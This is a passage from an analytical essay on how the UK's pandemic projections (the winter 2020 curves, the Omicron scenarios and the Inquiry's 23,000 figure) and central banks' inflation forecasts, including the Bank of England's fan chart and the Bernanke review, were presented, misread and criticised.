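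The government then corrected an error in the slides' six-week projections, which Vallance had described as more certain. According to City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*, the top of the range for early December fell from about 1,500 deaths a day to 1,010. The Jersey Evening Post gave the original figure as 1,400, with nearly 9,000 hospital admissions a day. According to a note on the corrected slides, the error was in the "interquartile ranges" and did not affect the insights from the analysis. An interquartile range covers the middle half of the results, so even if the models were right, there was a one in four chance of more than 1,010 deaths a day, the figure City A.M. called the "worst-case scenario".

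Vallance apologised to MPs for any confusion. He said in his defence that he had presented the winter curves as scenarios, that long-range modelling always carries heavy caveats, and that the six-week projections had recently tracked events closely. Chris Whitty said that much of his own advice did not depend on forward modelling. The number of COVID patients in English hospitals had doubled about every two weeks, from 536 on 7 September to more than 2,500 by the start of October and over 10,000 on 3 November.

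Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked whether the projections allowed for October's local restrictions, given that positive tests in Liverpool had fallen by nearly half. Vallance said they did, to the extent that the effects had shown up in the data. Whitty replied that infections had fallen mostly among young adults and were still rising among the older people who were likely to need a hospital bed.

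These answers explain why the advisers were worried, but not why they showed the winter curves. If the hospital counts and six-week projections were enough, the older chart added little except a very large number. But nobody has shown that 4,000 was wrong under the conditions the curve assumed. Daily deaths in England peaked at 1,328 on 19 January 2021, as the mathematician Oliver Johnson (2025) notes in *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'*. By then those conditions no longer held, because England had been through a second lockdown and entered a third, and a more transmissible variant, Alpha, had spread.

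Hallett used this episode to illustrate her finding that ministers mistook scenarios for forecasts. The government had used draft worst-case scenarios in its public case for the second lockdown, and the press and some politicians attacked the modellers when events did not match the scenarios. Whitty told her that the scenarios "were not presented as predictions" but that people often took them that way.

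The finding is fair to the modellers but a little too lenient on the advisers. Vallance himself presented the slide on television, and the BBC understood that he and Whitty had also used the graph in the meetings that led to the lockdown decision. Anyone who sees a curve when a lockdown is announced will reasonably take it as the reason for the lockdown, however it is labelled.

### The summer wave that stopped

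In June and July 2021 infections in England were growing by 3% to 6% a day, fast enough to double every two to three weeks, with R between about 1.2 and 1.4. On 19 July Step 4 of the government's "roadmap" removed most of the remaining legal restrictions. A model that held behaviour constant could only project further growth, and faster growth if people mixed more.

Instead, the epidemic turned around within days. So many people were told to isolate, often by a "ping" from the NHS contact-tracing app, that newspapers called it the "pingdemic". Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told MPs he thought it had reduced transmission more effectively in three days than any of the lockdowns (Science and Technology Committee, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2022). Yet Google's data on people's movements barely changed. In PoliticsHome's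 *Why is Covid modelling so controversial*, he also named England's run to the final of the Euro 2020 football tournament as something modellers could not easily have included in advance.

SPI-M-O said only that the pingdemic and other changes in behaviour coincided with the reversal and "may have caused" it. Hospital admissions then stayed between 500 and 1,000 a day until December, so the collapse in transmission did not last either. Advice from early September, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, put R between 0.9 and 1.1 and described the epidemic as apparently "in equilibrium".

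The MP Aaron Bell, who had once worked as a modeller in another field, complained that the models had lacked the latest vaccination data when MPs had to vote on Step 4. Old data was again part of the problem, though even perfect vaccination data would not have allowed modellers to predict the pings. Medley recalled that in September SPI-M-O had, unusually, stated which outcome it thought likely, and "we got it wrong". Both experiences discouraged modellers from saying which outcome was most likely when the next variant arrived.

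### Omicron, December 2021

The Omicron variant reached the UK in late November 2021 and was soon doubling about every two days. England was then under "Plan B", which included masks in some settings and advice to work from home. Two groups, at Warwick and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, modelled what might happen under Plan B and under stricter rules. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19* (2021), dated 15 December, combined their results in a table.

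| Rules assumed in England | Peak infections a day | Peak hospital admissions a day | Peak deaths a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | 600,000 to 2 million | 3,000 to 10,000 | 600 to 6,000 |
| Like April 2021 (Step 2 of the roadmap) | 400,000 to 1.5 million | 3,000 to 7,000 | 500 to 3,000 |
| Like March 2021 (Step 1 of the roadmap) | 200,000 to 1 million | 1,500 to 5,000 | 200 to 2,000 |

Above the table SPI-M-O wrote that these were "not forecasts or predictions", and explained that each range was a rough collation of many runs rather than the output of a single scenario. But in the same paper it also forecast that admissions were "highly likely" (a probability of 80% to 90% in its vocabulary) to reach 1,000 to 2,000 a day by the end of the year. Readers had to notice that only the forecast, not the ranges, came with a probability. A government briefing, also published by the UK Covid-19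 Inquiry, presented the ranges as what keeping to Plan B "would mean", but listed the main uncertainties underneath.

On 19 December SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19* (2021), written by the group's chairs, said nobody could assign probabilities to the different outcomes and advised against relying on the precise numbers. Ministers could not wait for better data, because by the time admissions rose noticeably it would be too late to lower the peak by much. The cabinet met that month and imposed no restrictions in England beyond Plan B, but the government sped up booster vaccinations and put extra hospital wards on standby.

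Deaths peaked at around 285 a day, less than half the bottom of the Plan B range. Bell gave MPs that figure and also compared a peak of 212,000 cases with the 600,000 to 2 million in the table. The comparison of cases is unfair because the 212,000 were positive tests, while the scenarios counted all infections, many of which nobody tested for.

One of several reasons Medley gave for the gap was the generation time, the interval between one infection and the next. Modellers had assumed that Omicron's was the same as that of Delta, the previous variant, but it turned out to be shorter. Estimates of R from the growth rate depend heavily on this interval. If infections grow at a rate of 0.4 a day, as SPI-M-O estimated, and each infection leads to the next after exactly five days, R must be about 7.4 (e raised to the power 0.4 × 5). If the interval is only three days, R is about 3.3. A variant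 with the lower R infects fewer people before the wave peaks, even though its early growth is the same.

The other main reason was behaviour. Medley said that around 15 December people cut their contacts by about as much as they had in a lockdown, without being ordered to. If he is right, the fairest comparison is with the bottom row of the table, and 285 deaths a day falls near the lower end of that row's range. SPI-M-O had warned that voluntary changes could make a "big difference in either direction", but it had not modelled any.

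Bell suggested to Medley that Danish modellers had come closer because they included voluntary changes in behaviour. Medley understood the Danish method as a simple rule that behaviour changes once admissions reach a certain level. He conceded that leaving this out of the British models was "maybe" an error, but he thought people's reactions had differed so much from one wave to the next that modellers would be guessing.

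The public dispute, however, was about how dangerous the modellers had assumed Omicron to be. Fraser Nelson, editor of *The Spectator*, a magazine critical of lockdowns, reported in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee* that JP Morgan analysts had found that the London School's study assumed Omicron was as severe as Delta. Nelson had asked Medley on Twitter on 18 December why nobody had modelled a milder variant. Medley replied that modellers "model what we are asked to model" and that decision-makers were interested only in scenarios that required a decision, according to City A.M.'s *Modellers exclude South Africa data indicating Omicron is milder than Delta variant*.

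Lockdown sceptics took this as an admission that the government had ordered frightening numbers. The sociologist Robert Dingwall accused the modellers of an "unquestioning response to the brief". In *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, published by the think tank Institute for Government, Sam Freedman called the reaction an unfortunate misunderstanding but accepted that Medley had created plenty of potential for confusion. Medley later told MPs that nobody instructs the modellers and that they choose what to model, but that there is no point in modelling something decision-makers don't care about.

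The documents support only part of the accusation. The London School did assume that Omicron was as severe as Delta. Warwick, however, also ran its model with Omicron 50%, 20% and 10% as severe, and at 20% it still projected a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day. SPI-M-O argued that a much milder variant would have to be more transmissible to explain the observed growth. The models did lack a case with a short generation time and a frightened public, but neither Nelson nor the bank's analysts had asked for one.

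SPI-M-O expected to wait four to six weeks for good evidence of Omicron's severity. Before the end of December, advisers' papers included a Scottish study that found lower rates of hospital admission with Omicron. Medley said that SPI-M-O sent the government no new modelling between 16 and 19 December but that more appeared the following week. He could not say how much weight ministers gave it.

Nelson did have a good question about who had set the brief. When Vallance defended SAGE in *The Times*, Nelson complained in *What Patrick Vallance doesn't say about Sage* that the question was still unanswered. A year later Medley told him that the modellers had "obviously made sure" that the people they dealt with understood the scenarios. In *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas*, Nelson took this to suggest that a few insiders had received an explanation that the public had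 not. That seems likely, since Medley told MPs that nobody had the job of explaining the modelling to the public.

Clark and Medley also disagreed about whether modellers should say which scenario is most likely. Clark argued that ministers have to judge the odds anyway, and that without help from experts they make an "uneducated guess". Medley said that once modellers point to one scenario, decision-makers look only at that one. He compared modellers to firms selling savings plans, which by law show customers several possible returns without saying which to expect.

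Medley had reason to worry, since one curve out of four had dominated the argument in October 2020. But withholding probabilities did not solve the problem, because newspapers picked out the worst case, as Medley himself complained. Clark's position seems better for questions like severity, where modellers could at least have ranked the possibilities. Medley said they might have done this by polling experts if they had had time. His "we don't know" was probably the honest answer about how the public would react to the news.

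### The Inquiry's 23,000

In November 2025 Hallett's inquiry published its report on political decision-making in the pandemic. According to its executive summary, modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week before the actual one, would have cut first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. News organisations around the world repeated the number, including Dawn in *UK Covid probe faults 'lack of urgency' for 'thousands of deaths'* (2025), as did the doctors' union, the BMA, in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*.

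The estimate came from Neil Ferguson's evidence and from a paper he co-wrote, *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). Knock and colleagues modelled transmission in each of England's seven NHS regions, fitting the model to data on deaths, tests, hospital patients and antibodies so that it reproduced the epidemic as it had happened. Then they changed the date of the lockdown and ran the model again.

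With the real dates, the model gave 48,600 deaths up to 1 July 2020. It gave 25,600 with a lockdown one week earlier and 132,800 with a lockdown one week later. The Inquiry subtracted 25,600 from 48,600 to get 23,000. That is a 47% reduction, so the 48% probably came from slightly different figures or rounding.

Knock and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 15,900 to 38,400 deaths for the earlier lockdown, about 10,000 to 33,000 (21% to 67%) fewer than the 48,600. They wrote that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths, but warned that it might also have led to a larger second wave unless the government had brought its autumn measures forward.

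The Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the executive summary in February 2026 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Letter from the Office for Statistics Regulation dated 19 February 2026*, 2026). Humpherson thought "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated how certain the modelling was, but he did not question the Inquiry's conclusions.

He also raised a more serious point about which measures the model had moved. The Office for Statistics Regulation had asked Ferguson this and was told that the model moved both the voluntary measures, announced on 16 March, to 9 March and the mandatory lockdown of 23 March to 16 March. The executive summary attributed the whole saving to the lockdown. Moving only the lockdown would presumably have produced a smaller saving, since infections would have grown unchecked for another week.

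The Inquiry replied the same day. Its secretary, Connah (2026), accepted in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that "established" was too definitive, and pointed out that the main report uses "estimated" and "could have". The Inquiry had introduced stronger checks on the statistics in its summaries and would publish the letter beside the report.

Connah conceded much less on the counterfactual. He wrote that Knock and colleagues had not made clear that they had moved the voluntary measures, and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". The clarification does change what the 23,000 figure means, although the paper was unclear and Hallett's view that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives also rested on other evidence. Connah did not promise to reword the summary.

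The statistician Simon Wood had a deeper objection to this kind of modelling. *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2020) worked backwards from the dates of deaths, using the time the disease usually takes to kill, to estimate when those people had caught the virus. Wood concluded that fatal infections in the UK were probably falling before the full lockdown, and that they started to fall in Sweden only a day or two later. If so, the voluntary measures and people's own caution had already reversed the epidemic's growth.

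*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the model of Knock and colleagues, in which transmission can change course only on the dates of major policy changes. If people had started to stay at home between two such dates, the model could not have represented this properly, and its estimate of the next announcement's effect might have included the earlier change in behaviour. Wood and colleagues rebuilt the model with fewer restrictions on R, and argued that the evidence does not show that full lockdowns were necessary to reverse waves of infection. They also criticised the fitting method, which used 96 simulated epidemics at a time to track some 700 quantities.

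Oliver Johnson answered that the speed of the decline matters, as well as whether R falls below 1. He used the lockdown of early 2021, when deaths in England fell by 28% a week and 33,773 people died in the 100 days after the peak. If deaths had fallen by only 10% a week, which would still mean an R below 1, about 65,100 would have died. He chose the 10% as an illustration, and the example comes from a different wave, so it does not confirm the 23,000. But it does show that the lockdown could have saved many lives even if Wood is right about when infections began to fall. Johnson also agreed with Wood and colleagues that continuing suppression well into the summer of 2020 does not seem to have been optimal.

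*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* supports the general size of the estimate, using a simpler method based on the growth of confirmed cases. It found that starting measures a week earlier would have meant about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. The paper states explicitly that this scenario moves both the voluntary and the mandatory measures. Like Knock and colleagues' study, though, it assumes that the measures caused the turn, which Wood disputes.

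On this evidence, the claim that acting a week earlier would have saved thousands of lives is much better supported than the claim that a mandatory lockdown would have saved 23,000. Wood's argument mostly affects how to divide the credit between compulsory and voluntary measures, and the Inquiry's summary credited only the compulsory ones.

### Age, conditions and the choice of curve

Labelling a projection "not a prediction" does not make up for omitting a condition it depends on. The winter slide and SPI-M-O's Omicron table both carried such a label, but readers needed more specific information. In October 2020 they needed to know that the latest estimate of R was already below most of the range used for the curves. In December 2021 they needed to know that if people stayed at home out of fear, the row for stricter rules would describe England better than the row for Plan B. Even a careful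 reader of the original paper could not have found the condition behind the 23,000 figure, which came out only because the regulator asked Ferguson.

Projections go out of date faster when the epidemic is moving faster. The Cambridge curve was obsolete within three weeks. With Omicron, the London School had to change its assumptions within days because the variant was outpacing its first scenarios. The events behind an estimate about the past don't change, but criticism of the estimate builds up. Wood's first paper was five years old when the Inquiry used the word "established".

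In each case one number came to stand for many, but different people selected it. In 2020 the advisers showed four curves, and debate came to focus on the highest. In 2021 the modellers declined to single out a number, and journalists picked one. In 2025 the Inquiry printed the central figure of a range without its upper and lower limits. The modellers also made mistakes, including the faulty interquartile ranges and the unexplained counterfactual, but their documents were usually more cautious than the briefings and summaries that drew on them.

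The cases also differ in how easily outsiders could catch the mistake. The Cambridge curve covered three past weeks, so two critics with a screenshot could test it over a weekend. The Omicron scenarios took a few weeks to compare with events, and people still disagree about which row to use. Death counts can't test a counterfactual such as the 23,000, so people can only examine the model and its assumptions, which is harder.

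The objections also came at different times. MPs approved the second lockdown the day before the regulator wrote to Vallance, so its criticism could affect only later briefings. The row over Omicron started before the government had settled its Christmas policy, and ministers then did less than the scenarios seemed to warrant. The row may not have been the reason, because by then there were signs that people were already staying at home, and new evidence on severity was arriving.

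## The record of central banks to 2023: the central forecast and its failure

Pandemic modellers could say, often correctly, that they had never made a forecast. Central bankers can say this less easily, because they publish a forecast every quarter and anyone can compare it with the official inflation figure a year or two later. UK inflation rose from 0.4% in February 2021 to 11.1% in October 2022, and the Bank of England's forecasts missed most of the rise.

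### Why the forecast became so important

The UK adopted an inflation target in 1992, after it left the European exchange rate mechanism and no longer set interest rates to support a fixed value of the pound. A change in interest rates takes a year or more to have most of its effect on prices, so a committee that waited for inflation to leave the target would always act late. The economist Lars Svensson argued in 1997 that a central bank with an inflation target is really targeting its own forecast, and should choose the interest rate expected to bring inflation back to target without too much unemployment.

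Publishing the forecast also let outsiders judge a decision without waiting two years for the result. The Bank's early forecasts assumed that interest rates would stay unchanged. If the Bank projected 2.8% inflation in two years on that basis, readers could work out that rates would probably have to rise.

The MPC later based its main forecast on the interest rates that financial markets expected. According to the Bank of England, its economists treated this version as the one to judge when they assessed the fan charts in 2005. Traders then learned to infer from the forecast whether the MPC agreed with their expectations. An inflation projection above 2% in the second or third year meant that the MPC thought the rates markets expected were too low. Bernanke found that this signal had become harder to read, because after large shocks the MPC often published forecasts in which inflation returned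 to target only slowly.

### How the Bank put a forecast together

Staff built the near-term inflation forecast by adding up separate forecasts for the prices of individual goods and services. For later periods, they adjusted the previous forecast for new data, the outlook abroad and any change in the conditioning assumptions. For market interest rates, they used an average over about three weeks. From 2019 to 2022, they assumed that energy prices would follow futures contracts for six months and then stay flat.

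The official benchmark model, COMPASS, simulates the decisions of households and firms, and assumes that they use all available information and fully trust the Bank to hit its inflation target. They therefore always expect 2% inflation in the long run, and inflation in the model always returns to 2%. Bernanke found that it tended to return too quickly. By the time of his review, though, staff used COMPASS mostly to combine results from other models with human judgement and to check that the totals added up.

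MPC members signed off the forecast as their "best collective judgement", a phrase that nobody has defined. They knew it would be their main public explanation for the decision, and tried to make the two consistent. Several people at the Bank asked whether the forecast was an input to the decision or something the MPC produced alongside it. If it was partly the second, the forecast could have great authority in public but much less influence on the vote.

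### The mathematics of the fan chart

The Bank of England's first published forecast charts, from 1993, showed inflation as a single line with a shaded area around it. The shading extended by the average forecast error of the previous ten years, so inflation should have fallen inside it just over half the time. But readers paid too much attention to small changes in the line, and many thought the edges of the shading were the highest and lowest possible values. *The Inflation Report projections*, a 1998 article by the Bank economists Britton, Fisher and Whitley, explains why the Bank replaced this design with the fan chart in February 1996.

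The MPC makes three choices about inflation at a given date. It chooses the most likely value, or mode. It chooses the width of the range around that value, starting from past forecast errors and adjusting if the future looks more or less uncertain than usual. It also chooses a skew, which makes a miss on one side more likely than on the other.

In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks and gave their members windfall payments. The Bank assumed that people would spend only a little of this money in the first year, but thought higher spending was more likely than lower. To turn such a risk into a skew, staff put the alternative assumption into a model to see how much it changed inflation, then multiplied the change by the probability the MPC gave that assumption. Suppose higher spending would add one percentage point to inflation and the MPC gives it a 40% chance. The mean,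 which is the average of all possible outcomes, is then 0.4 points above the mode, so a mode of 2% gives a mean of 2.4%.

The MPC's choices define a two-piece normal distribution, which consists of halves of two bell curves joined at the mode. Each half has its own spread, meaning the standard deviation of the bell curve it came from. The mean is given by:

mean = mode + 0.8 × (upper spread − lower spread)

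where 0.8 is the square root of 2/π, rounded. With a mode of 2%, a lower spread of 1 and an upper spread of 1.5, the mean is 2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 2.4% again.

The probability on each side of the mode is proportional to that side's spread, so the upper side has 1.5/2.5, or 60%. Inflation of 3% is one percentage point above the mode, or 0.67 upper spreads, and about half of the upper side's probability lies beyond it. The chance of inflation above 3% is therefore about 30%. If both spreads were 1, the upper side would have 50% of the probability and about 32% of that would lie above 3%, so the chance would be about 16%.

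| Mode of 2% in both cases | Both spreads 1 | Lower spread 1, upper spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Chance of inflation above 3% | 16% | 30% |
| Chance of inflation below 1% | 16% | 13% |
| Range of the whole fan (90% of outcomes) | 0.4% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 4.5% |

A newspaper that printed only the most likely value would report 2% in both cases, although the chance of inflation above 3% is nearly twice as high in one as in the other.

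To draw the chart, staff start at the mode and move outwards on both sides until they have covered 10% of the probability. They colour this band darkest, then add pairs of lighter bands until they reach 90%. They leave the last 10% blank, so the outcome should fall outside the bands of even a perfect fan chart one time in ten. In the skewed example the darkest band runs from about 1.9% to 2.2%, so the mean lies outside it.

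In *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, Wallis (1999) objected to centring the chart on the mode. The mode is the best single forecast only if a miss of a tenth of a point is as bad as a miss of five points, which Wallis thought unrealistic. Because the risks at the time were mostly that inflation would be higher, the mode was also below the mean of the forecast distribution.

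### Before the 2008 crisis

In August 2008 the MPC's central projection was that output would be broadly flat for about a year and then recover, but the economy was already shrinking. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed a month later, and UK output fell by about 6% before it began to recover, far below the bottom of the fan chart. The MPC had kept Bank Rate at 5% since April, while inflation was well above target and rising. It next cut the rate on 8 October and had reduced it to 0.5% by March 2009.

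Such a deep recession fell outside the fan partly because Bank staff set the fan's width by starting from the forecast errors of the previous ten years, an unusually calm period. Those errors reflected only the kinds of mistake that had already occurred.

The forecast kept its central place. In 2012 David Stockton, a former head of research at the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and criticised its habit of making only small changes from one forecast to the next. He also suggested that the MPC vote on the forecast, which it declined to do. COMPASS, the model the Bank adopted after the crisis, still had no detailed financial sector, and Bernanke found that the Bank had not invested enough in the other models meant to fill such gaps. Inflation stayed between 0% and 3% from 2015 to 2019, and the Bank's typical error a year ahead was only about 0.6 points, probably in large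 part because the economy was calm.

### Forecasts and decisions, 2021 to 2022

In May 2021, when the latest inflation figure was 0.7%, the Bank of England (2021) projected a "temporary period of modestly above-target" inflation, mainly due to energy prices. It described these developments as "transitory", and its Monetary Policy Committee voted unanimously to keep Bank Rate at 0.1%. In his opening remarks, Governor Andrew Bailey called the risks to the inflation projection "broadly balanced" (Bank of England, 2021).

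The first miss came within weeks, when inflation in May was 2.1%, 0.3 points above the Bank's forecast and higher than all 33 forecasts in a Reuters poll (Scottish Financial News, *Bank of England: Inflation set to rise above 3%*). In August the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2021) still described above-target inflation as temporary and forecast a return to 2% in about two years. The MPC now expected inflation of about 4% at the end of the year but again held rates unanimously (Sheen, 2021, *BoE holds rates at 0.1% but warns of further 'temporary' inflationary pressure*).

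| Forecast | Inflation projected | Inflation that followed | Decision on Bank Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Just above 2% in late 2021, then about 2% | 5.4% in December 2021 | Held at 0.1% |
| August 2021 | About 4% at the end of 2021, 2% in about two years | 5.4% in December 2021, 6.7% in August 2023 | Held at 0.1% |
| November 2021 | Peak of about 5% in April 2022 | 9.0% in April 2022 | Held at 0.1% |
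| December 2021 | Peak of about 6% in April 2022 | 9.0% in April 2022 | Raised to 0.25% |
| May 2022 | Peak of about 10% in late 2022 | Peak of 11.1% in October 2022 | Raised to 1% |
| August 2022 | Peak of just over 13% in late 2022 | Peak of 11.1% in October 2022 | Raised to 1.75% |

When the Bank of England kept Bank Rate at 0.1% in November 2021, markets expected it to rise to about 1% by the end of 2022. According to the Bank's *Bank Rate maintained at 0.1%* (2021), inflation on that path would be just below 2% at the end of the three-year forecast and then probably fall a little further. Because the Bank's target was 2%, traders who knew how to read the forecast would conclude that they were expecting too many rate rises. Bank Rate ended 2022 at 3.5%.

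The MPC also said that it would need to raise rates "over coming months" if the economy developed as projected, yet it voted 7–2 to wait. The government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, had closed at the end of September with just over a million jobs still on it, and members wanted to see what happened to unemployment. The committee therefore relied on the forecast for the direction of policy but waited for more data to decide the timing.

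Bloomberg (2021) reported that most economists had expected a rate rise and that Bailey called the vote to hold rates a "close call". The two dissenters, Dave Ramsden and Michael Saunders, warned that inflation would probably stay above target for several years unless rates went up. Staff had just forecast 4.5% inflation for November, but it turned out to be 5.1%. In the Bank of England's *Bank Rate increased to 0.25%* (2021), the MPC raised its expected peak for inflation again, after prices for core goods (which exclude food and energy) and, to a lesser extent, services were higher than it had expected.

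Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Wholesale gas prices nearly doubled between the Bank of England's May and August forecasts, and the Bank raised its assumption for October's increase in the cap on household energy bills from 40% to 75%, according to the CBI, a business lobby group. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee raised interest rates by the most in 27 years and forecast a recession, the BBC (2022) reported.

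This time the inflation forecast was too high. Staff could include only announced government policies, so they had to assume no further help with energy bills, although almost everyone expected some. When the government announced a limit on bills in September, the forecast's assumptions stopped holding, as an epidemic projection's do when ministers act.

The Bank of England's *Bank Rate increased to 3%* (2022), issued that November, records another large rise, with two members voting for smaller ones. This time the MPC projected a long recession, based on market expectations that Bank Rate would reach about 5.25% in 2023. Bailey publicly distanced the committee from this central forecast, telling reporters that the MPC's own view of the right rate was closer to leaving it at 3%, which would mean a much shallower recession.

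Bernanke blames much of that miss on the interest rate assumption, but this explanation seems incomplete. Bank Rate did reach 5.25% in August 2023, so markets had been right about the peak, yet the long recession didn't happen. Falling gas prices probably explain some of the difference.

The MPC also used the skew of its fan chart to give more weight to its worries about persistent inflation without raising its most likely figure. Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes Ramsden speaking of a "historically large skew" towards higher inflation at the November press conference. This is a legitimate use of the chart, but journalists rarely showed the fan, so most people would have seen only the most likely figure.

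### The Bank's defence and the critics' reply

Bailey blamed Russia for the energy prices behind the August 2022 forecast. Bernanke's review, which the Bank commissioned, gives a fuller defence. By June 2022 oil cost about two and a half times as much as at the start of 2021, and by August UK gas cost more than six times as much. Supply chains were also badly disrupted. Other central banks made errors of similar size, and outside forecasters' errors in forecasting UK inflation a year ahead were almost identical to the Bank's.

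Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, may have been inclined to sympathise with central bankers facing a large shock. But the Bank's figures support him on energy. In November 2021 the MPC published an alternative scenario in which energy prices followed futures markets for the full three years. Inflation fell faster in that scenario than in the main forecast, so relying more on the markets would have made the forecast worse.

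The war is a poor explanation for the errors of 2021, however, because inflation was already 5.1% in November, three months before the invasion, and the surprise that month came largely from core goods. The similarity of everyone's errors doesn't prove that they were unavoidable either. Economists at different institutions read the same data and use similar theories, so they can share a mistake, as epidemic models can. Bernanke allows that any weaknesses in method were probably common to central banks in general.

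Critics point first to slow updating. The Bank started each forecast from the last one, as Stockton had complained in 2012, so a mistaken view of the economy could survive for several rounds. The projected peak in inflation rose from 5% to 6%, then 10%, then 13%. Bernanke regards repeated misses in the same direction as a strong sign that forecasters should rethink their model, though a run of unexpected rises in gas prices would produce the same pattern. Staff could separate the two causes by rerunning old forecasts with the energy prices that actually followed and measuring the remaining error. The Bank did some analysis of this kind, but its software made the work slow.

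The other criticism is that the models pulled forecast inflation back to target. Each forecast in 2021 had inflation near 2% within two or three years, however high it was expected to go first. COMPASS has this result built in, but it can't be the whole explanation because staff no longer relied on it much. The market path for interest rates may have had a similar effect, since traders form their expectations assuming the Bank will do whatever is needed to reach 2%. MPC members also had a reason to favour such forecasts, because one that stayed far above 2% would have led people to ask why they were not raising rates faster.

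The MPC's adjustment for persistent wage growth corrected some of this but did not change the models. In 2023 the Bank's governing body commissioned Bernanke's review, whose recommendations included dropping the fan chart.

### The Federal Reserve and "transitory" inflation

The Federal Reserve publishes its policymakers' individual projections without names, rather than a forecast they have agreed on. Its staff also write a forecast, which stays secret for five years. In March 2021 the policymakers' median projection was for 2.4% inflation that year and 2.0% the next. From April the committee's statements attributed higher inflation largely to "transitory factors", and people remembered that word as the forecast. Nobody could score it, because the statements gave no number or time limit. By September inflation on the Fed's preferred measure was 4.4%, and in late November the Fed's chair,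 Jerome Powell, told senators it was probably time to retire the word. The Fed began to raise rates in March 2022, and inflation peaked at about 7% that summer. The anonymous projections had spread responsibility for the numbers, but the whole committee had used the word "transitory" and was embarrassed by it.

### The European Central Bank

European Central Bank (ECB) staff write the bank's published forecast and policymakers do not sign it off, so they can disagree with a bad forecast more easily than MPC members can. In 2021, however, they promised not to raise interest rates until inflation was forecast to reach 2% well before the end of the forecast period and to stay there. Few other central banks gave a forecast such a formal role in their decisions. In December 2021 staff projected inflation of 3.2% for 2022 and 1.8% for each of the next two years, so the condition was not met. The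 projections for 2023 and 2024 proved too low, but they directly supported keeping rates unchanged. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, had said that a rate rise in 2022 was unlikely. Inflation averaged 8.4% in 2022, and the ECB raised rates that July.

### Australia: a condition heard as a promise

In March 2020 the board of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) said it would not raise interest rates until it was making progress towards full employment and was confident that inflation would stay within its 2% to 3% target band. In November 2020 it added that it did not expect to raise rates for at least three years, and in February 2021 it changed this to "until 2024 at the earliest". The date was a projection with a stated condition, and it followed from the RBA's forecast that wages would grow slowly.

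The RBA also made the date look firmer by buying government bonds to hold the interest rate on those maturing in April 2024 at 0.1%, which would have made little sense if it expected to raise rates much sooner. Banks offered cheap fixed-rate mortgages, and at the peak close to 45% of new housing loans had fixed rates. Traders became sceptical of the date during 2021, but it remained prominent in public debate.

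The RBA dropped the bond target in November 2021, although its central scenario still had no rate rise before 2024. It raised rates in May 2022. Many Australians thought it had broken a promise. SBS reported that Philip Lowe, the governor, told a Senate committee he was sorry that people had acted on the guidance and ended up in a position "they don't want to be in".

In its review later that year, the RBA accepted that the date had drawn attention away from the conditions. It also admitted that the board had considered describing the uncertainty more fully but worried that this would "muddy" the message and make the policy less effective. The board had concentrated on insuring against a very bad recession, and said nothing in public about what it would do if the economy recovered faster than expected.

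The RBA's guidance was meant to change behaviour. If borrowers had treated 2024 as only one possibility, they would have borrowed and spent less, and the policy would have done less to support the economy. But the confidence that made the guidance useful in 2020 also made it harmful when the forecast failed. The RBA thinks a shorter or vaguer timeframe would have been better, and it has gone back to guidance that mostly avoids dates. It has not ruled out stronger guidance in another emergency.

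Hamilton says in *The curious case of RBA forward guidance* that the attacks on the RBA's credibility strengthened calls for an independent review. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, announced one in July 2022. It was the first since Australia adopted its current approach to monetary policy in the 1990s, according to the RBA Review (2023).

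## The record of central banks since 2024: scenarios in place of the fan chart

Ben Bernanke published his review of the Bank of England's forecasting on 12 April 2024, and the Bank promised the same day to act on all 12 of his recommendations. It has since reorganised its quarterly report around scenarios, and members of its Monetary Policy Committee now explain their votes individually. But the Bank still publishes the fan chart, which Bernanke wanted it to drop, and in 2026 it left out the central forecast only once.

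### What Bernanke recommended

Bernanke made three groups of recommendations: to improve the Bank's software, data and models; to make the forecast more useful to the MPC when it sets interest rates; and to explain the committee's views and decisions better to the public.

Ben Bernanke thought the Bank of England's fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations", added little to what the Bank could say more directly, and got little public attention. The bands could not show what might push inflation off course, or what the MPC would do about it. He wanted the Bank to drop the charts and describe risks mostly in words.

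He also wanted staff and MPC members to agree on a few alternative scenarios early in each forecast round and to publish some of them beside the central forecast, so that readers could see which risks the committee was insuring against. He wanted the MPC to put less emphasis on the central forecast because it assumes the interest rates that markets expect, and members may disagree with those. He said that when they do disagree, as in November 2022, they should be "exceptionally clear" about it.

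In its reply, the Bank of England (2024) explained why a single forecast had once been enough. When shocks are small, a central bank can raise rates if forecast inflation is above target, cut them if it is below, and use the same forecast to explain the decision to the public. When shocks are large, the right interest rate may depend on risks that a single forecast leaves out. The Bank agreed that fan charts had not worked well with the public, but said it would have to consider carefully whether scenarios could replace them.

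### What the Bank's watchers objected to

Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review* collects 28 responses from academics and City economists, many of whom had worked at the Bank or sat on the MPC. Several contributors were angry about the state of the Bank's models. Chris Giles of the Financial Times asked how the Bank's management had let them get into "such a mess", and the Oxford economists David Hendry and John Muellbauer asked why the Bank had needed such basic advice.

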